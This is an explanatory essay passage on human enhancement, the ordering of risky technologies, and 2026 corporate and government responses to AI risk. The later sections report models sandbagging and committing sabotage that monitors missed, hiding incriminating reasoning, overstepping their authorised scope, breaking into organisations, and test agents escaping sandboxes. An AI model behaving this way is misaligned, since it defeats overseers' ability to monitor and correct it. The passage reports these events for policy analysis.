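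A trait that makes people behave better in one setting can also do harm in another. Armies, for example, rely on cooperation. In *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, Fabiano (2018) warns that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could increase conflict between groups, because it might also make people favour their own side. Fabiano still considers moral enhancement extremely desirable, provided that its developers aim for a balanced set of virtues instead of boosting one trait.

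Waiting for moral enhancement would also do harm. Harris points to the people who would die of diseases that smarter scientists might have cured. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral enhancement itself needs faster science, which cognitive enhancement could provide. Stopping research because malicious people may misuse the results would therefore prevent moral enhancement too.

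Persson and Savulescu answer that society can pursue both kinds of enhancement and direct some of the faster research towards moral enhancement. They deny wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, but in 2008 they saw reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future", according to Carter and Gordon. The later position is easier to defend, but it gives up much of the claim that moral enhancement should come first.

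Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* proposes introducing enhancements in two stages. At first, only scientists working on moral enhancement would get new cognitive enhancements, and only after psychological screening. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could have it, and people who accepted it could then get cognitive enhancement too.

They argue that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to include anyone who wants to destroy humanity. At a rate of one in 10 million, a group of 1,000 would contain 0.0001 such people on average. But people who work with dangerous knowledge are not a random sample. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The second stage works only for treatments that people choose for themselves, so it cannot be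 used for embryo selection, which may produce the largest gains in intelligence.

Carter and Gordon also doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate goals, because wisdom belongs to both. Pavarini and colleagues similarly argue that improving someone's attention can improve their moral behaviour. This may well be true of most people, but the 2008 argument is about a tiny minority, and someone can think clearly and still want to kill.

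### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from a preference for things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest checking for this by asking people who think that raising human intelligence would make the world worse whether lowering it would make the world better. Most would say no, which implies that intelligence is already at the best level, at least compared with slightly higher or lower ones.

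It would be a surprising coincidence if slightly raising human intelligence and slightly lowering it would both make the world worse. If we plot how good the world would be at each level of intelligence, the line may have several peaks, but this is true only at a peak, and most points are not peaks. Anyone who thinks we are at one should therefore be able to explain why.

Bostrom and Ord also imagine a poison that gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. Scientists offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison gradually disappears, so people become smarter than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Yet the result is the same as if healthy people had taken the gene therapy.

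The test exposes an unexamined preference for the status quo well, but it is less useful for judging existential risk. Someone who fears AI and biological weapons above all could pass it by consistently saying that lower intelligence would be safer, since a less intelligent humanity would probably develop both more slowly.

There can also be good reasons to keep intelligence at its present level. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because clothes, vehicles and buildings fit people of today's height. Laws and institutions may similarly fit people of today's intelligence. They reply that society would have to adjust to higher intelligence only once, while the benefits would be permanent. However, if humanity went extinct during the adjustment, that loss would also be permanent.

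They also acknowledge that the test is less decisive for large changes. A change of five IQ points probably doesn't overshoot an optimum, but a change of 50 might. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise, and that opponents have another way to meet its challenge.

To discuss unknown risks, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature, medicine or nuclear weapons, so the story gives more reason to expect large effects than good ones.

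### How smarter people might affect the risk from AI

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk from AI, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) gives reasons to expect the opposite. Benson-Tilsen mainly considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points that would be open to everyone. He works on achieving such gains, so he has a stake in the answer.

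He makes the strong assumptions that everyone will die if anyone builds genuine artificial general intelligence before researchers solve alignment, that alignment is extremely hard, and that any research bringing such AI closer is bad. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject most of this. On their view, much of the extra AI research that smarter people did could be beneficial.

Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that it is easier to harm than to help, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Someone can build a dangerous AI by trial and error, whereas researchers may have to get a safe one right the first time, which requires theory and foresight. Because good outcomes need more ideas, he expects extra intelligence to promote them more than bad ones. He also expects smarter societies to govern themselves better. And if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would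 be less reason to build advanced AI.

He also hopes that smarter AI developers would understand the danger and stop. Recent events give limited support for this. The head of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, while his company kept training new models.

He is pessimistic mostly because different things hold back AI research and regulation. Blue-sky AI research is short of difficult ideas, so smarter people could speed it up a great deal. It is also hard to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers. Regulation is more often short of time and political attention. Somebody has to explain the danger to officials and voters, who then need time to absorb it and negotiate, and a new generation of geniuses would not make most of them think faster.

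Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI needs 20 more years of research, while protection against it needs eight years of research followed by ten years of lawmaking. Protection would then be ready after 18 years, two years before the AI. If smarter people doubled the speed of all research but not of lawmaking, the AI would arrive after ten years and protection after 14.

Alignment research has a similar problem. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI developers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results, while alignment researchers have to understand one constraint before they can work on the next. Alignment researchers also can't yet experiment on the kind of AI that worries them most. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would not change which one finishes first.

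If many people were moderately enhanced, they would probably choose their work for pay and personal interest, as talented people do now. A reader of the second essay observed that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none are trying to reduce the risk from AI. A few exceptional thinkers might help more if alignment depends on a small number of very hard ideas. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar distinction, but he assumes that everyone would have access, which rules out enhancing only the people most likely to work on safety.

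### Which order would be safest

Trying to bring protective technologies forward and delay dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Twenty years later, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into a principle for governments and research funders, and distinguished three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less likely to go wrong. For AI, an example would be a reliable way to detect deception.
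- Defensive technologies limit the harm it does, as a fast vaccine would after a biological attack.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal.

Cognitive enhancement might help people make AI safer, defend against its misuse, or do the scientific work that companies want AI for. But if it mainly sped up AI research, it would be one of the technologies to delay.

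Enhancing people before developing AI would give humanity more capable decision-makers for its most dangerous transition. Developing emulation before AI might do the same if the emulations were accurate copies of trustworthy people, but humanity would then face two dangerous transitions. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from the dangers of later technologies.

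Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and emulation 3 per cent, both invented figures. If AI comes first and a safe AI removes the danger from emulation, the total risk is 10 per cent. If emulation comes first and changes the risk from AI to x, the total is

$$0.03 + 0.97x.$$

This is below 10 per cent only if x is below about 7.2 per cent, so emulation would have to cut the risk from AI by more than a quarter to be worth putting first.

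If AI comes first and goes well, it could help with everything else, such as working out how brains store memories or which genetic variants affect thinking. But people would face the largest danger with only their present abilities. AI also seems most likely to come first if nobody intervenes.

### Whether smarter people could arrive in time

A child born from an embryo selected in 2028 would turn 25 in about 2054, later than most current forecasts for advanced AI, which fall between the early 2030s and 2050. Only AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every occupation, 2098, leaves the child much time for a career first. Current methods would also raise the child's IQ by only a few points.

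Larger gains would take longer. In the discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant guessed that, leaving out delays from regulation, $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. If that work began in 2026, the first people to benefit would turn 25 between about 2057 and 2062. Another participant guessed that enhancement would take about 50 years, because researchers would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up before attempting larger changes.

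Spending more on enhancement would change which technology came first only if AI arrived between the new date for enhancement and the old one. Suppose a programme brought the first large group of enhanced adults forward from 2060 to 2055. If AI had a 2 per cent chance of arriving in each of those five years, the programme would have about a 10 per cent chance of putting the enhanced adults first. That could still be worth paying for if they greatly reduced the risk. Benson-Tilsen considers it worthwhile partly because he sees a substantial chance that advanced AI is many decades away.

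Drugs and implants would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but neither has produced a large, lasting gain in healthy adults' intelligence. Emulation is no more likely to arrive in time, since even Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human brain is the late 2040s.

Anyone who wants smarter people to oversee the arrival of advanced AI would probably have to delay AI by decades, unless progress slows on its own. A delay that long would have serious drawbacks and could fail if one country refused to take part. If it succeeded, people of ordinary intelligence could use the same decades to work on AI safety, which would leave less for the enhanced generation to do.

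### Who could change the order

Bostrom has conjectured that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually develop every important basic technology. If he is right, people cannot prevent these technologies from arriving, but they may be able to choose when each one does.

Governments have influenced when technologies arrive before. Subsidies helped make solar panels about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s, and legal bans have probably delayed heritable editing of human embryos. Both were easier to influence than AI is. People already wanted what solar power offered, and few parents need edited embryos to have healthy children. AI already earns billions, so companies and countries have strong reasons to resist a delay.

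Attempts to change the order can also backfire. Money meant for emulation could end up helping AI developers. Benson-Tilsen points out that if one country enhanced its people and refused to share the method, its rivals might rush to build AI before they fell behind.

Another question is who has the right to decide. A few wealthy donors could bring forward enhancement or emulation without consulting everyone else who would live with the result. Cremer and Kemp's objection to letting a small group set the rules for existential risk also applies here. A government has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, but no government represents the whole world.

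People who disagree about the order can still support technologies that would help in any order, such as faster vaccine production and more secure software. Even these need some care over timing, because a tool that helps maintainers find flaws in their software is dangerous if attackers get it first.

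## How governments and companies have responded to AI so far

Governments that restrict AI early may impose unnecessary rules, but waiting for firm evidence may make them act too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". It is worse for AI than for most technologies because new models appear every few months, while a good study or a new law usually takes years.

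Some measures avoid much of the dilemma of whether to act before the odds are known, because they produce evidence. A rule requiring companies to report accidents is a small burden if AI turns out to be safe, and provides early warning if it doesn't. Stopping research is a far greater sacrifice, so people reasonably want stronger evidence before they support it. Most responses so far fall between these two.

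### If-then commitments

The leading AI companies have made commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y comes first". For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, it won't let anyone outside the company use the model until expert testers have tried and failed to get around its filters. People who disagree about when models will gain that ability can still agree on the promise, since it requires almost nothing of the company until they do.

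Mengesha credits these policies with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers. But each trigger covers only one kind of danger, so the policies can miss a disaster that spreads from one kind to another, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. A commitment also fails if the company's tests don't detect a dangerous ability, or if the company rewrites the commitment once keeping it becomes expensive.

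### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework's highest level is Critical. In hacking, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI was to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

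On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these precautions without having confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

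OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests that confirmed it. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in the software that runs website code in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. The process took 27 days from the first announcement to the release.

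The safeguards were mainly training and monitoring. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. In a set of such requests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic monitors check the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

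It is hard to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI built a test modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face, using very hard tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol took the bait in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters off, it completed attacks outside its assignment more often than Sol did. The versions and the tests differed, so both results could be right. After an accident, a company will naturally train and test against that kind of accident, but the model may still overstep in settings it wasn't prepared for.

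The monitoring, one of the main safeguards, became less reliable with Astra, even though Astra made it more necessary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The monitors did not notice when testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, and they sometimes missed sabotage that testers had asked it to commit. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break rules overall.

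The episode is a moderately encouraging test of adaptive policy. OpenAI had chosen a warning sign in advance, saw it, and changed its plans within a day. But the company also set the threshold, ran most of the tests, and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. It never fully halted development, and continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

The threshold also came too late to prevent the July break-in, in which models below Critical, OpenAI's highest level, broke into another company. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, was not involved. A threshold based on ability could not have prevented the attack, because much of the problem was that OpenAI had left its existing monitors off. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

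### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

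Anthropic's main argument, a serious one, was that if careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development. A company that falls behind also loses the advanced models it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over governments.

Any company can argue that it should continue because the others would. If they all do so, none will stop, even if all of them think the danger is too great. The old promise mattered most when competition was close, which is when the new policy gives it up. Mengesha similarly criticizes a provision that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them, calling it a relaxation of commitments.

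OpenAI still commits to slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, so the two companies may differ less in practice than their written policies do.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some work in 2026. The table shows what they stopped and why.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
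| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, and outside tests of hacking ability | Security concerns, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
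| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error in September | 11 days, until 1 October |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new date announced |

In every case, the company decided when to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided when to resume training, and neither needed a regulator's approval.

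OpenAI used the first pause to rebuild its defences. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that send the most serious alarms to the company's safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. This rule makes stopping the default, which is unusual in a business that competes on speed. The monitors add roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models they watch. That extra computing is wasted if the models would have behaved well anyway, but nobody knows how to find out without monitoring them.

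During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. Engineers repaired the weaknesses before training resumed. OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet and hide it from the monitors. Delays are valuable because they allow this kind of learning, although a search that found many flaws in 11 days may well have missed others.

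Outsiders could check very little of this. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The best outside evidence comes from METR and Redwood Research, which each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to try out what they call an embedded evaluation. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

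OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose what the company removed. An inspection under these terms can help a company that wants to find its faults, but it is a weaker check on one that wants to hide them.

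Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. That decision is the strongest sign that a company will give something up for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to public use. But holding back one version is a much smaller sacrifice than falling a year behind, and no company has yet had to decide whether to fall that far behind for safety.

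### What the law requires

Laws can bind companies that don't want to cooperate. The European Union, California and New York have passed some of the most important AI laws, and Illinois has also passed legislation. The table compares these laws with the White House accord, which is voluntary.

| Rule | When it applies | What developers of the most advanced models must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
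| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test for and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
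| New York | From January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an outside auditor, involve the board | None |

The EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the Act, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. The EU has postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not its rules for general-purpose models.

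California's law mainly requires companies to publish their own safety promises and keep them. A company can still weaken a promise, as Anthropic did, if it publishes the change and explains it, so the law does more to discourage companies from weakening promises secretly than from doing so openly. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because they may be the only people outside management who know about the dangers.

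None of these laws requires a licence to train a powerful model. Most of their duties begin when a company prepares to release a model, but the July break-in happened during internal testing. California does ask the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to send summaries to a state office every few months. That is too infrequent to stop an attack that takes days.

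### The White House accord and talks with China

The American federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on reviewing the most advanced models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

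Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unexpected access to other systems, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor examines both the monitoring and the internal team's checks. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method.

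A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and the accord has no public board to inspect the auditors. American financial auditing had a similar weakness until Congress created such a board after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed the AI accord. The accord has deadlines, though missing one would be embarrassing but not illegal. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They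 also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what a country may build. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit nuclear weapons either, but it reduced the danger of a misunderstanding, and treaties that did limit them followed within a decade. The new channel could be useful in the same way if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether someone had ordered it.

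### The case for stopping and the case for slowing down

Some people think these measures are far too weak. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI.

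The most detailed argument for a ban is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a superintelligence trained with today's methods would almost certainly pursue goals of its own and defeat humanity, and that developers could not learn from the failure because nobody would survive it. They therefore want a worldwide treaty that puts advanced chips under international monitoring and stops research towards superintelligence, with military force as a last resort against data centres that break the rules.

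Their confidence goes well beyond the evidence, since each step of their argument could fail. For example, training methods that work on weaker systems might also work on stronger ones. But the case for a ban does not require near certainty. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could support a ban if it was likely to work and the time gained was likely to reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument to test their method for judging whether decision-makers understand a system. They observe that it may be useful to learn that decision-makers cannot understand a highly advanced AI. A government that could not get an explanation of why a system was safe would have a good reason to refuse permission, whatever its estimate of the risk.

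Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace instead of a stop in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His three steps are outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In an open letter, employees of AI companies have also called for pacing. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

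Pacing is easier to begin because evaluators are useful even if nobody slows down, but the harder steps have barely started. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so governments would probably have to permit or organise the agreement.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a ban is that if the United States stopped, China might take the lead, and China has the same worry about the United States. Supporters of a ban answer that this is why they want a treaty, and that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. That answer persuades only governments that believe in the danger. A government that thinks it can control the technology has a reason to build it first, and on the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

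A treaty also needs inspectors who can detect cheating. At present, this looks possible for the largest training runs. They use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. But better methods will make smaller data centres sufficient. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 of the same chips in five years:

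$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^5} \approx 410.$$

Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research for this reason. But policing ideas is much harder than counting chips, and it threatens ordinary freedom much more. A ban based on chips alone might therefore gain several years but not decades.

A ban on superintelligence would also deprive people of benefits, such as new cures, while it lasted. Supporters reply that it would leave today's AI in use and allow specialised systems, such as programs that design drugs. This is a good answer for much of medicine, but it is less complete for general models, because improvements that make a model a better scientist may also bring it closer to the forbidden level, and there is no agreed test for where that level is.

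Whoever enforces a ban might also gain too much power. An international authority that controlled chips could abuse that control, and a treaty that exempted military projects would leave the most dangerous systems under military control. Even pacing might help today's leading companies keep smaller rivals out. But an unrestricted race can also concentrate power if one company or country wins it. The objection is strongest against a ban that lasts until small data centres are enough to build the banned systems, because enforcing it would then mean monitoring far more people.

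### What an ordinary citizen can do

One person has very little influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe, but politicians respond when enough voters raise an issue. A specific request is more useful than general alarm. A voter could ask a representative to support public inspection of the auditors that AI companies hire, or incident reporting that covers internal tests. Both would produce evidence that sceptics and worried people could use, so a voter can support them without settling on a probability of extinction. In January and February 2027, anyone can also check whether the companies that signed the accord have met their deadlines, and complain if they haven't.

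People who work with AI have more direct influence. An employee who sees a serious danger can find out which laws protect people who report it before deciding what to do. In an ordinary office, whoever sets up an AI agent can limit its access to the files and accounts the job requires, and require a person to approve payments and deletions.

At home, the most useful precautions are routine ones, such as installing updates promptly and keeping a backup that is not connected to the internet. These protect against attackers of every kind, human or AI. During its September pause, OpenAI discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool inside much popular web software. Brotli's programmers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they released the corrected version only after OpenAI told them.

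Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary too much to justify basing larger decisions, such as whether to train for a profession or save for retirement, on a single date. Someone who spent their pension because the world might end in 2032 would be in serious financial trouble if they were still alive in 2050. A person can take the risk seriously, give time or money to reducing it, and still make plans that would turn out well if the warnings proved wrong.
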